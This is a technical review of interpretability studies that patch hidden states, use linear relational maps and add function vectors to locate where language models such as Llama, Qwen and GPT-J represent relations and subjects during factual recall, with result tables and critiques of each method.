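Agarwal replaced noise with matched swaps and measured the delay between relation and subject in four models. The prompts came from eight families: capitals, official languages, past tenses, present participles, plurals, opposites, comparatives and chemical symbols. Each family had 12 to 33 items, used in prompts such as "The past tense of walk is". The items fill the place of the subject, but Agarwal calls them entities because some are verbs or chemical elements.

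Agarwal tested two kinds of swap at every other layer, producing a curve of success rates for each. To transfer the relation, Agarwal patched the final token from "language of France" into "capital of France" and counted "French" as a success. To transfer the subject, Agarwal patched from "capital of Japan" instead and counted "Tokyo" as a success. Agarwal defined the onset as the first tested layer where the success rate exceeded 0.4 and stayed above it at the next tested layer.

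| Model | Layers | Relation onset | Subject onset | Gap | Gap as share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 12 | 43% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 44% |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 10 | 31% |

The gaps of 10 to 16 are differences between layer numbers, not counts of "tested layers" as Agarwal describes them. The sweep tested every other layer, so the gaps cover five to eight steps.

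The donor and receiver are both about France, so copying the donor's answer could also produce the relation curve. The wrong-entity control, which uses "language of Japan" as the donor, succeeded in 79% to 86% of cases at each model's best layer. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, no patch at that layer copied the donor's answer. The best layers (14, 14, 26 and 20, in the order of the table) are 4 to 10 layers after the onset. Copying is unlikely at the onset because the subject curve was still near zero there.

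The same kind of prompt pair also shows how the two influences compete across the network. "French"-type answers dominated the middle layers, and copied answers such as "Japanese" dominated the late ones. The donor's answer took over at layers 18, 18, 32 and 24, always within two layers of the subject onset. Agarwal treats the matching peaks of this competition and the wrong-entity control as converging evidence. But the donors and receivers differ in the same ways in both experiments, so their agreement is closer to a repeated measurement than to an independent test.

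The controls support the middle-layer result. Random vectors produced either kind of transfer at most 0.8 percent of the time, and putting a run's own state back preserved the answer at least 99.2 percent of the time. Donors with an unrelated subject and relation made the model apply the relation under study in at most 3 percent of cases. In late layers, however, these donors overwrote the output in 92 to 97 percent of cases. By then the final token's state largely determines the answer, so almost any replacement changes it.

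Agarwal also tested where the model holds information about the subject before that information affects the final token. For 83 pairs of prompts with the same relation, Agarwal patched either the subject's own token or the final token.

| Patched position | Early and middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Subject's token | 90–100% success | 2–4% |
| Final token | About 2.4% | 88–97% |

Agarwal infers that the model has the subject's information early but sends it to the final token late. The first half needs little proof, since patching "Japan" over "France" in the lowest layers amounts to editing the prompt. The depth at which patching the subject's token stops changing the output is more informative. The switch came at layers 18 to 20 in Llama-3.2-3B, 20 to 22 in Llama-3-8B, 32 in Qwen2.5-3B and 24 to 26 in Phi-2, again close to the subject onset.

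In a fourth experiment, Agarwal added vectors to the final token's state instead of replacing it. In middle layers, vectors for changing the relation worked in 62 to 77 percent of cases, while vectors for changing the subject worked in only 1 to 25 percent. In late layers, the subject vectors worked in 43 to 95 percent of cases.

The information that reaches the final token late may be the answer rather than the subject. A patch could produce "Tokyo" whether the donor's state encoded "Japan" or already encoded "Tokyo". Geva and colleagues found evidence that the answer is what reaches the final token. In 68.2 percent of their GPT-2 XL prompts, the output of at least one attention layer at the final token pointed most strongly to the word that the model went on to predict. If the newer models work the same way, the final token receives the relation first and then the finished answer, and the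 subject may never control it separately.

Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) also studied Llama-3.2-3B in *Paths Not Taken*, converting the final token's states into words. The top word most often named the relation, such as "religion", at layer 16, where it did so in 43.3 percent of English prompts. Correct answers began to appear at layer 15, and their share peaked at layer 21. That range fits Agarwal's subject onset at layer 18. But Agarwal's relation onset, at layer 6, comes ten layers before the peak in relation words. A relation can apparently influence the answer well before this method can convert it into words.

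### Thresholds and models

The gap between relation and subject onsets depends heavily on how onset is defined. But when Agarwal repeated the calculation with four success thresholds, the relation came first in all 16 combinations of model and threshold.

| Model | Relation onset at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | Subject onset at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | Gap at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6, 6, 6, 14 | 16, 18, 18, 18 | 10, 12, 12, 4 |
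| Llama-3-8B | 4, 6, 10, 14 | 18, 20, 20, 20 | 14, 14, 10, 6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12, 14, 16, 22 | 32, 32, 32, 32 | 20, 18, 16, 10 |
| Phi-2 | 8, 12, 14, 18 | 22, 24, 24, 24 | 14, 12, 10, 6 |

The subject onset hardly changes with the threshold, because transfer of the subject rises abruptly. Transfer of the relation rises slowly, so its onset shifts by 8 to 10 layers between the lowest and highest thresholds. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 cuts the gap between the two onsets from 31–44 percent of the network's depth to 14–28 percent. The order of the onsets is well supported, but the figure of 10 to 16 layers comes from a single threshold.

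In Llama-3.2-3B, the relation onset stays at layer 6 up to a threshold of 0.4, then jumps to layer 14 at 0.5, so the success rate must have leveled off near those values between the two layers. The curve averages six pairs of relations, so this could happen if about half the pairs transferred by layer 6 and the others only near layer 14. In that case the average would be misleading, because no single layer would describe when "the relation" takes effect in this model, and a separate curve for each pair would be more useful.

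Layer numbers do not carry over well between models, even as a share of depth. At a threshold of 0.4, the subject onset is 64 percent of the way through Llama-3.2-3B and 89 percent through Qwen2.5-3B. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLPs had a key role in storing facts in GPT-style models, while facts depended more on attention in Qwen-based models. Anyone intervening in a new model should run a new sweep.

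### Past tenses and comparatives

Wang and colleagues found an exception to their three stages. When the model had to give the past tense or comparative form of a word, the subject had a clear effect at the final token from the first layer, while the effect of the relation rose gradually. They suggest that applying a grammatical rule doesn't require many layers of working out what the word means. Yet Agarwal included past tenses and comparatives and reports that the relation comes first.

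Agarwal gives no onsets for individual families, but the published counts make it unlikely that strong results for countries hide a reversed order for grammar. The six pairs of relations are probably capital and language, past tense and participle, and opposite and comparative, each in both directions. These six families contain 132 prompts, and the fractions in Agarwal's controls match that total. Half the prompts would then be about countries and half about words.

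Llama-3-8B had the lowest score in the wrong-entity control, 0.79, or about 104 successful patches out of 132. Even if all 66 country prompts succeeded, at least 38 of the 66 word prompts (58 percent) must have succeeded too. By the same calculation, at least 73 percent of the word prompts succeeded in Phi-2. Patching the final token in early and middle layers transferred the subject in only about 2 of 83 pairs across all eight families. So for most of the word prompts, the relation controlled the final token before the subject did.

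The difference in method is a better explanation. In Agarwal's tests, the receiver's intact subject can outweigh a weak trace of the donor's. Wang and colleagues covered the subject with noise, so no intact subject competed with the restored trace of "walk". Their method can therefore detect subject information that is too weak to affect the output in Agarwal's tests. Both results would hold if the final token picked up a trace of the word in early layers but the word determined the output only in late layers.

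Grammar prompts may also make such a trace unusually helpful, because the answer often starts the same way as the subject. If a tokenizer splits "taller" into "tall" and "er", repeating "tall" gives the correct next token without using the relation, whereas repeating "France" doesn't help produce "Paris".

Older studies that converted states into words give some support for an early trace of the subject. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) reports that GPT-2 Medium and Bloom favored the input word before they favored the answer. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), the country stayed more probable than its capital until layer 10. But the 2023 tests included capitals as well as past tenses, so the early trace is not specific to grammar, and the overlap between "tall" and "taller" may explain more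 of the exception. Running both methods on the same grammar prompts, with answers that share no tokens with the subject, would test this.

### The relation's own tokens

A later study of the same two model families seems to put the relation somewhere else entirely. Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, gave every hidden state in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B three scores. Each score is the denoising effect of restoring that one state, measured by the probability of the answer. The relation score uses noise on the relation's tokens, the subject score uses noise on the subject's, and the object score uses noise on both. Wang and Xu counted any score above 0.05 as high, meaning a rise of more than five percentage points. High relation scores fell almost entirely on the relation's own tokens, and high subject scores on the subject's. High object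 scores all fell on the final token. From these maps Wang and Xu defined three sets of states:

| States | Position | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The subject's tokens | 0–14 |
| Relation | The relation's tokens | 0–10 |
| Object | The final token | 15–31 |

They go on to exchange these states between prompts, and they conclude that the model confines each kind of knowledge to the relevant tokens.

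This is compatible with a relation stage at the final token if the relation starts at "capital" and attention then passes it to "is", after which changes at "capital" have less and less effect. The layer ranges fit this account reasonably well. In Mistral-7B, the relation begins to matter at the final token at layer 4 and is still the only influence there at layer 15. States at the relation's own tokens stop being useful at about layer 10, so both places matter from about layer 4 to layer 10. Geva and colleagues also found that states outside the subject were ready for use very early, with most of the change occurring in the first layer.

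The claim that the relation is confined to its own tokens is harder to accept. Restoring a noisy word in the lowest layers directly undoes the damage, so high scores there are almost guaranteed. The final token must also get a high relation score in the last layers, because its state there determines the prediction. Wang and Xu reasonably label those late states "object", but their map sorts states by their most natural label, and a state labeled "object" can still depend on the relation.

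Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Relation Also Knows*, also added noise to the relation but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They restored the output of one MLP or one attention layer at a time. In prompts such as "The mother tongue language of Isabelle Breitman is", restoring outputs at the words before the subject had almost no effect. Averaged across layers, the effect at the last token was 2.23 percentage points in GPT-2 XL and 3.15 in GPT-J, and at most 0.06 at any other position. In Llama-2-7B the difference was much smaller, with an effect of 0.06 points at the last token and 0.01 or 0.02 elsewhere.

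The two studies restored different things. Restoring the complete hidden state at "language" replaces everything at that position, including the noise. Restoring a single MLP output adds one clean contribution to a residual stream that is still noisy, so it can hardly repair the word's representation. Liu and colleagues' result suggests that much of the further processing of the relation happens at the last token, but it doesn't show that the model can do without the states at "mother tongue language of".

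"Last token" is also ambiguous in these prompts, because "is" ends both the relation phrase and the prompt. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) separates these roles for facts that a model learned through additional training. When the last token was not part of the relation phrase, the model still recalled the fact at the last token. The end of the prompt therefore seems to matter more than the word there, at least for recently learned facts.

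### The order of subject and relation

Wang and colleagues found their clear three-stage pattern in prompts that put the subject before the relation. When they reversed the order, using "If I want to know the capital of France, the answer is" and "Tell me that the capital of France is", the relation still took effect before the subject did, but the gap was less distinct. Their text describes the stages in these prompts as less obvious, but the figure caption describes them as obvious. They suspected that word position in the prompt affects how the model distributes its attention.

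Geva and colleagues had also split their results by whether the subject or the relation came first. Information from the subject reached the final token in the same range of layers in both orders. Blocking information from the relation did more harm when the relation came first, and the harm was spread across all layers instead of forming a clear early peak. They attributed the difference to the special role of the first token, which belongs to the relation phrase in these prompts.

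Noise may contribute to the weaker pattern in Wang and colleagues' experiment. In "the capital of France", noise on "capital" spreads to the state at "France". Restoring the relation at the final token does not repair the subject the model draws on, so the relation looks less effective than it is. In "Given France, the capital of this one is", the noise comes after "France" and cannot reach it.

Agarwal's results fit this explanation. All of those prompts put the relation first, yet the relation led the subject by at least 10 layers at the main threshold. With a matched swap, the state at "France" may be specific to a question about capitals, but it is undamaged. The model could still use it to answer "French", so reading "capital of" first had not limited that state to capitals. Agarwal did not test prompts with the subject first, so it is unknown whether the gap would be even wider in that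 order.

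## Moving a relation from one prompt into another

At some layers, the final token's state seems to determine which relation the model applies, but not the subject. If so, transplanting that state into a prompt about a different subject should make the model apply the same relation to the new subject. Wang and colleagues tested this prediction.

### The transplant test

The donor prompt combines a subject s1 with a relation r1, and the receiver combines s2 with r2. For example, the donor could be "Given Japan, the capital of this one is" and the receiver "Given France, the currency of this one is". (Wang and colleagues call the donor the "reference prompt" and the receiver the "source prompt".) The test has four steps:

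1. Run the donor prompt and record the final token's hidden state after every layer.
2. Run the receiver prompt, replacing the final token's states with the donor's from the first layer up to a chosen end layer.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual. Every other position, including "France", keeps its own states.
4. Record how highly the model ranks "Paris" and "Tokyo", then move the end layer up by one and repeat.

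If the model outputs "Paris", the answer for (s2, r1), only the relation was transferred, whereas "Tokyo", the answer for (s1, r1), means that the donor prompt's subject or already computed answer was also transferred.

For capitals, the result depended sharply on the end layer:

| End layer | Answer for (s2, r1), like "Paris" | Answer for (s1, r1), like "Tokyo" |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0% | 0% |
| 5–8 | 7.5% | 0% |
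| 9–17 | 88.3% | 3.5% |
| 18–32 | 3.3% | 94.1% |

The other nine relations followed the same pattern. With an end layer from 9 to 17, the model gave the intended answer in 82.3 to 91.3 percent of cases across all ten relations. With a later end layer, it gave the donor's own answer in 87.3 to 97.5 percent.

Transplants ending in layers 5 to 8 rarely worked, although the relation had begun to affect the final token at about that depth in the noise experiments on Mistral-7B. This is probably because the receiving prompt's own relation is intact, so the donor's relation has to outweigh it.

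Wang and colleagues copied the final token's states at the end layer and all earlier layers. For a one-token answer, this is equivalent to patching a single hidden state, as Agarwal did, because the end layer's copied state replaces everything the earlier copied states led to, and no later position can attend to them. With a longer answer, the two methods can differ because the model can attend to all the copied states when it predicts the second token.

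The percentages are averages over each range of layers, but Wang and colleagues describe the successes as coming particularly toward the end of the relation stage. That is hard to reconcile with an average of 88.3 percent over nine layers. For currencies, the two percentages in the last range add up to 101.6, possibly because some donors and receivers had the same answer, as two countries that use the euro would. A copied answer would then also count as a successful transfer of the relation. Wang and colleagues kept the subjects from overlapping but mention no such rule for the answers. The problem could also affect religions, sports and colors, which have few possible answers. Capitals are largely unaffected, so they give the most reliable of the ten results.

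### Prompts without a relation, and prompts with the wrong one

Wang and colleagues also removed the competing relation from the prompt. They gave the model only a subject, as in "Given France," or "France-", and inserted a relation state at the last token. They call such a state an entity connector because it links a subject to an answer when the prompt contains no relation.

In Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, inserting the state was about as accurate as using a complete prompt for most relations, and occasionally more accurate. It was noticeably less accurate for finding a star's constellation or a company's chief executive. The choice of donor subject made little difference. The prompt "Given France," doesn't mention a capital, so the relation must have come from the inserted state.

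The relation rewriting experiment put the same kind of state into ordinary questions, as when a question about Germany's currency produced "Berlin". For each relation, Wang and colleagues combined 10 subjects with 100 other relations, using four phrasings. Some questions made no sense, such as one about the taste of Germany. The intended answer appeared 71.5 to 91.8 percent of the time, depending on the relation. Multiplying the inserted state by 1.5 or 2 changed these figures by at most 2.3 percentage points.

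The comparison with rewording the prompt is weaker evidence. For capitals, inserting a state succeeded 86.5 percent of the time and rewording succeeded 15.8 percent, but Wang and colleagues tried only one kind of rewording, such as "Actually, I am asking the capital city." The 15.8 percent is surprisingly low for a chat model, and the scoring may be partly responsible. If the answer had to come first, a reply that began "The capital of Germany is" would have counted as a failure. The experiment shows that inserting a state can redirect an answer, but it doesn't show that a clearly worded request would fail to do so.

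The two lowest scores were for a superhero's true name (71.5 percent) and a superhero's enemy (72.5 percent). Both relations take the same subjects and have characters' names as answers. Models may know less about superheroes, or some transplanted states may specify little more than the type of answer, such as "a city", which is usually enough to get from France to Paris. A better test would use two relations with the same type of answer, such as "capital of" and "largest city of", which for Australia should give Canberra and Sydney.

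### Swapping states at the words themselves

Wang and Xu ran related tests on the states they had labeled subject, relation and object. They replaced these states in the receiver with averaged states from the donor, then compared the model's prediction with its prediction when they changed the words themselves. They counted only the first token of the answer. The table gives the results for country capitals in prompts of the form "The capital of France is", and the range across six relations and two sentence patterns.

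| Test | States replaced | Expected answer | Capitals | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject only | Subject's tokens | Donor's subject with receiver's relation | 97.1% | 92.4–97.3% |
| Relation only | Relation's tokens | Receiver's subject with donor's relation | 93.6% | 92.3–94.9% |
| Object only | Final token, later layers | Donor's answer | 100.0% | 99.1–100.0% |
| Dual | Subject's and relation's tokens | Donor's answer | 91.1% | 88.5–92.7% |

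Wang and Xu conclude that the three sets of states work as separate components, like the input, body and output of a function. The experiment's design partly explains why the results fit this conclusion. Copying the final token's last state can hardly fail, and replacing every state at "capital" from the lowest layer upward is close to editing the word. The dual test combines the two swaps, and for capitals its score is close to the 0.909 expected if the swaps failed independently (0.971 × 0.936).

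The relation-only test is more informative because the donor also has a different subject. In "The capital of Japan is", the states at "capital" cannot contain anything about Japan, which comes later. The 93.6 percent result therefore comes from states that cannot contain the donor's subject. This is the strongest guarantee in any of these experiments, but it applies only to states at the relation's own words and does not cover those at the final token.

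The second sentence pattern put the subject first, as in "Given Japan, its capital is", so the states at "capital" could contain information about Japan. The relation-only test still succeeded 94.8 percent of the time, which means any such information had little influence on the answer.

### Moving a question between contexts

Variengien and Winsor used a version of this test, which they call request patching, to move a question from one story to another. They divide each prompt into a request R (the question) and a context C (the story) and write the correct answer as R(C). They then patch the final token's state from a prompt with R1 and C1 into a prompt with R2 and C2. If this moves only the request, the model answers R1(C2).

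In Pythia-2.8b, which has 32 layers, the outcome again depended on the depth of the patch. Patching before layer 13 had little effect, and the model answered the receiver's own question. With a patch at layers 15 and 16, it answered the donor's question from the receiver's story. With a patch after layer 27, it gave the donor's answer, which came from the donor's story.

Variengien and Winsor used tasks from six domains, ranging from text understanding to coding. Request patching reached at least 70 percent on their measure in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task. It also worked when the donor and receiver prompts came from different templates, which suggests that the transferred state does not depend on the particular sentence that produced it.

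They extend the account to factual recall, treating the relation as the request and the subject as the part that stays in the original prompt. The parallel is reasonable because the results of Wang and colleagues and of Agarwal show the same progression from no effect to a moved relation to a copied answer. In retrieval, though, the answer is already in the receiving prompt, so a successful patch doesn't depend on what the model knows about the subject.

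### How much of the response moves

Chen and colleagues used an experiment with replaced subjects to measure how closely a transferred change reproduces the effect of changing the prompt itself. The receiving question had to supply the relation, which is the reverse of a relation transplant.

In one of their examples, the subject is SLIB, a piece of software. They replaced "SLIB" with "JDeveloper" in two donor questions about its programming language and recorded how the hidden states changed halfway through the model. They then added a weighted average of those changes to a question about who developed SLIB and ran the remaining layers. Finally, they replaced the name in that question directly to see what the change should have been.

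They measured the effect on two correct answers about JDeveloper: its developer, Oracle Corporation, and its programming language, Java. For the developer question, the score is the log probability of "Oracle Corporation" minus that of "Java". For the language question, it is the other way around. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the changes in these two scores when JDeveloper replaces SLIB. Chen and colleagues split them into two parts:

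relation-selective shift s = (δ₁ + δ₂) / 2

shared shift h = (δ₁ − δ₂) / 2

The shared shift moves both questions toward the same answer. The relation-selective shift moves each question toward its own answer.

In an invented example, suppose δ₁ is +3 and δ₂ is −1. Both questions have moved toward "Oracle Corporation", the developer question by 3 and the language question by 1, so the shared shift is 2 and the relation-selective shift is 1. Suppose a transferred change produces +2 and −2. It reproduces the shared shift exactly but none of the relation-selective shift. Its error is 1 on each question, while predicting no change would give errors of 3 and 1, or 2 on average. The transfer therefore halves the average error without reproducing anything specific to either relation.

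Chen and colleagues found a similar result in several small models. The table shows the share of error removed on their original 140 test questions, using donor prompts about the other relation. Negative numbers mean the transfer increased the error. The Llama and Gemma tokenizers normally put a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before every prompt, but the first experiments omitted it. Qwen's tokenizer does not add one.

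| Model | All error, without BOS | All error, with BOS | Relation-selective error, without BOS | Relation-selective error, with BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 45% | – | 9% | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49% | 57% | −11% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22% | 68% | −10% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | – | 50% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 41% | 20% | 3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14% | 65% | −7% | 49% |

The problem is clearest in Llama-3.2-1B. Without the BOS token, the transfer removed almost half of the total error but increased the relation-selective part. This was possible because the relation-selective shift accounted for only 9 percent of the variance in that model's responses, compared with 38 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on two more sets of questions. They could not show a clear reduction in relation-selective error on any of the three sets for any of the three small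 models without the BOS token.

The BOS token matters most for Gemma. With it restored, the two Gemma models removed 58 to 69 percent of all error across the three sets. Models often direct a lot of attention to the first token, and Gemma-2 works worse when BOS is missing. Restoring BOS also made the true changes larger, so the percentages with and without it are not strictly comparable.

The results with the BOS token limit the finding that small models mostly reproduce the shared shift. With the token, Gemma-2-2B removed 36, 52 and 40 percent of the relation-selective error in the three sets, so its earlier failure seems to have come largely from the unusual input. Llama-3.2-1B gave mixed results (8, 41 and 18 percent). The finding holds best for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had its normal plain-text input throughout. Model size alone therefore does not explain these results well.

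Chen and colleagues also checked whether the receiving model's later layers contributed anything. They added the donor's change in output scores directly to the receiver's scores, instead of adding the hidden-state change. In Qwen2.5-7B, this increased the error by 28 percent, whereas adding the hidden-state change reduced it by 51 percent. Much of that gap arose because the donor prompts were about the other relation. When they were about the same relation, the advantage of the hidden-state change shrank in most models, and a planned test did not confirm the advantage in any of the six.

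Donor prompts that ask for no particular fact, such as "Tell me about SLIB", provide better evidence that the receiver supplies the relation. Chen and colleagues added the same change from these prompts to both questions, so any shift toward each question's own answer had to come from the question itself. They grouped the questions into 99 blocks, each with two replacements and two relations. The change reduced relation-selective error in 60 to 83 of these blocks, depending on the model. It also did better than random changes and changes from a different replacement. The evidence is weakest for Llama-3.2-1B, where these results were not significant after correction for all 223 tests in the study.

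A single state was usually a poor substitute for the complete change. Chen and colleagues compared copying the change token by token across the subject's name with the best of 90 ways of adding a single vector. Halfway through the layers, the best vector removed 13 to 48 percent of the error, while the token-by-token change removed 48 to 70 percent in the larger models and 47 to 65 percent in the small ones. The comparison covers subjects whose names span several tokens, so it doesn't show that a relation state at the final token is incomplete.

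These percentages also don't measure how often a model would give the right answer. Without the BOS token, the answers that Chen and colleagues scored had a median combined probability of only about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ in the small models. When they let the models write freely after a transfer, the output contained the answer produced by a real replacement for only 5 to 23 percent of questions. That experiment recorded the change differently, which may explain part of the gap.

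### Whether the donor's subject leaves a trace

Wang and colleagues infer from their transplants that the relation states contain no subject information. But those states may still contain a trace of "Japan" that is too weak to override the subject information the later layers get from the "France" token.

Several experiments show that models read the subject this late. In Agarwal's four models, replacing the state at the subject's token in middle layers still changed the answer, although the final token already controlled the relation there. Variengien and Winsor found that attention heads above the patched layer attend to the receiver's context. When Chen and colleagues blocked attention from the answer positions to the subject's tokens in the upper half of the model, only 3 to 15 percent of the benefit from changing the subject's states remained in Qwen and Llama. More than half remained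 in Gemma, so the later layers can apparently also get the subject from other tokens.

In Agarwal's steering experiment, adding a vector for a new subject in middle layers usually failed to change the answer. This suggests that the transplant test would miss even a fairly strong trace of a subject, so the absence of "Tokyo" after a transplant is weak evidence that the state contains nothing about Japan.

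Wang and colleagues also plotted the relation states in two dimensions and found a separate cluster for each relation, whatever the donor's subject. This shows that differences between relations are large compared with differences between subjects. However, a two-dimensional plot can easily hide small differences within a cluster, and the clusters may partly reflect wording, since the donor prompts for one relation share the same words.

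A more sensitive test would compare donors that differ only in their subject. A researcher could take the "capital of" state from prompts about Japan, Brazil, Egypt and other countries, insert each into the same receiver, and record the score of every capital. For Japan, the measure would be

trace = logit of "Tokyo" with Japan's state − average logit of "Tokyo" with the other countries' states

All the donors carry the same relation and disturb the receiver in a similar way, so a consistently positive value would mean that the state from the Japan prompt favors Tokyo specifically. The receiver should contain no subject, as in "The answer is", so that no other subject can outweigh the trace. Blocking attention to "France" would be less reliable because other tokens may also carry information about the subject.

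The researcher also needs to measure the test's sensitivity. They could add 1, 5 and 10 percent of the difference between Japan's and Brazil's late-layer states to a relation state and find the smallest amount that produces a detectable preference for Tokyo. If the unaltered states produce no preference, any trace that the model can use is probably smaller than that amount, though the states could still contain information that the model never uses. Wang and colleagues already used each of eleven subjects as the donor for each relation, so their design would need only the additional scores and a receiver without a subject.

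## Narrowing the search to heads, neurons and directions

A relation state that works in a new prompt can still contain a lot of other information, such as the language of the donor prompt or a little information about its subject. Replacing only part of the state, or only what a few components add to it, should transfer less of this information. But every way of choosing that part relies on an assumption about how the model represents relations. A relation might be a linear map, the combined output of a few attention heads, a group of neurons, or a direction in the space of hidden states. An experiment can succeed even when the assumption it relies on is wrong.

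### Relations as linear maps

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the relation in what the model does to the subject. Once the prompt fixes the relation, the remaining layers compute a function F. It takes the state s at the subject's last token and produces the state o from which the model predicts the object. F is nonlinear, but near any one subject s₀ a first-order expansion approximates it:

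F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b, with b = F(s₀) − Ws₀

W is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in each number in s changes each number in o. If F were exactly linear, every subject would give the same W and b. Hernandez and colleagues calculated W and b for eight subjects and averaged each. Each of the eight prompts began with the other seven facts, to make the relation clear. They call the result a linear relational embedding (LRE).

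The averaged W points in roughly the right direction but understates how much o changes from one subject to another, by a factor of about four for capitals. They therefore multiply it by a constant β, which gives

object ≈ βW · subject + b

Setting β to 2.25 for GPT-J raised average faithfulness from 43 to 59 percent. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the LRE predicts the same next token as the full model. The fit varied widely between relations. Ranges in the table cover different wordings of the prompt.

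| Relation | Faithfulness in GPT-J |
|---|---|
| Superlative of an adjective | 92–93% |
| Capital of a country | 84–87% |
| Sport of an athlete | 78–81% |
| Occupation of a person | 41–46% |
| Chief executive of a company | at most 6% |

Almost half of the 47 relations exceeded 60 percent. GPT-J named 69 chief executives correctly, so missing knowledge does not explain the poor fit for that relation. The relations with the worst fit tend to have people or companies as answers, and Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these sets of answers may be too large for a linear code at one layer. A poor fit can also result from the estimation method. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) uses a different linear probe and finds linear structure that earlier methods missed, most clearly for tense and truthfulness.

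To test whether the model uses this structure, Hernandez and colleagues ran the map backward. GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". To get "guitar", they calculated the change in the subject's state that should turn the old output o into the new output o′:

Δs = W†(o′ − o)

W† is an approximate inverse of W that keeps only W's strongest directions. The edit worked 92 to 94 percent of the time for capitals and 81 percent on average, about as well as inserting the other subject's state. But the edit changes the subject and leaves the relation in the prompt, so the result supports W as a description of how the model reads a subject. It does not show that W and b contain the relation in a form that could be moved to another prompt.

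*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two. They worked with OLMo-3-7B, where the LRE for capitals has a faithfulness of 87.5 percent and the LRE for a person's father only 7.5 percent. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, they combined the constant b from one relation with the subject term βWs from the other.

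| Constant from | Subject term from | Correct answers for the constant's relation |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Capital | 12 of 22 |
| Capital | Largest city | 12 of 22 |
| Capital | None | 0 of 22 |
| Largest city | Largest city | 12 of 22 |
| Largest city | Capital | 8 of 22 |

The relation seems to be mostly in the constant, and the subject term is largely interchangeable. The numbers are small, though, and even the complete LRE missed 10 countries that the model answered correctly.

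The same study explains much of the variation between relations. Rohweder and colleagues built a linear readout from the prompt "{} is known for", which names no relation, and measured how highly the readout ranked the model's answers. Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with LRE faithfulness (0.43 to 0.69 in six other models). A relation apparently looks linear when its answer is already prominent in the subject's state. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, but it is a good reason not to treat linearity as a property of the relation alone.

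Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, also doubt that these maps are specific to their relations. They applied each map to the subjects of every other relation. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a character trait were interchangeable, with a faithfulness of around 65 percent in any combination. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as gender or country. The result for capitals and largest cities suggests that some maps are more specific than that.

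All these scores are based only on the first token of the answer, which can make a map look better than it is. When asked for a person's university, OLMo-3-7B predicted "University" for 54 of 91 people. An LRE can match that prediction without identifying any university.

Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, use the inverted map to find a direction for each answer, such as "located in France". They apply W† to the object's state minus b, average over the training prompts with that object, and scale the result to unit length. They also average over all the object's tokens, which avoids the first-token problem. To make the model place Paris in Germany, they subtract the direction for France from the state at "Paris" and add the one for Germany, at every layer. In Llama-2-7B, the directions identified the right answer 81 percent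 of the time, and the edits made the new answer more probable than the old one 78 percent of the time, compared with 73 and 69 percent for a standard linear classifier.

Each of these directions represents a relation and an object together, so it is better suited to changing a fact than to isolating a relation. Finding one also requires several subjects with the same object, which excludes capitals. Chanin and colleagues also warn that a correct answer may not reflect a stored fact. For example, GPT-J names Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person named Eastwood.

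### Function vectors

A function vector represents a relation by what a few attention heads add to the final token. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted such vectors from prompts that list example pairs, such as "Italy: Rome, Japan: Tokyo, France:". No word in the prompt names the relation, so the model has to infer it. The method has four steps:

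1. Run many such prompts for one relation and average each head's output at the final token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer show the relation.
3. Insert one head's average into the shuffled run and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises. This is an indirect effect, measured by denoising.
4. Average these effects over many tasks, choose the heads with the largest averages, and add up their average outputs for the relation of interest.

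Todd and colleagues built the vector from 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads. They gave the model a prompt containing only a new input word and added the vector to the final token's state about a third of the way through the network. Across six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5 to 57.5 percent in GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 percent in Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. On capitals, GPT-J reached 83.2 percent. These figures cover only questions the model answers correctly when it sees ten real examples.

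Narrowing helped here, since adding the average of the complete final-token states gave only 9.5 percent in GPT-J. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. With the vector for capitals, GPT-J continued "When you think of Netherlands," with "you think of Amsterdam".

Averaging over many prompts removes most of what is specific to any one subject but keeps what the answers have in common. When Todd and colleagues converted the capitals vector into words, the top five were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. They then built substitute vectors that matched only the top 100 words. For capitals, the substitute still scored 58.1 percent, so much of the original's effect may come from making names of capitals more likely in general. For opposites, the substitute scored 4.8 percent and the original 48.2, so the original must carry something else. The vector for translating English words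 into French sometimes made GPT-J continue the whole sentence in French, so it carried more than the requested task.

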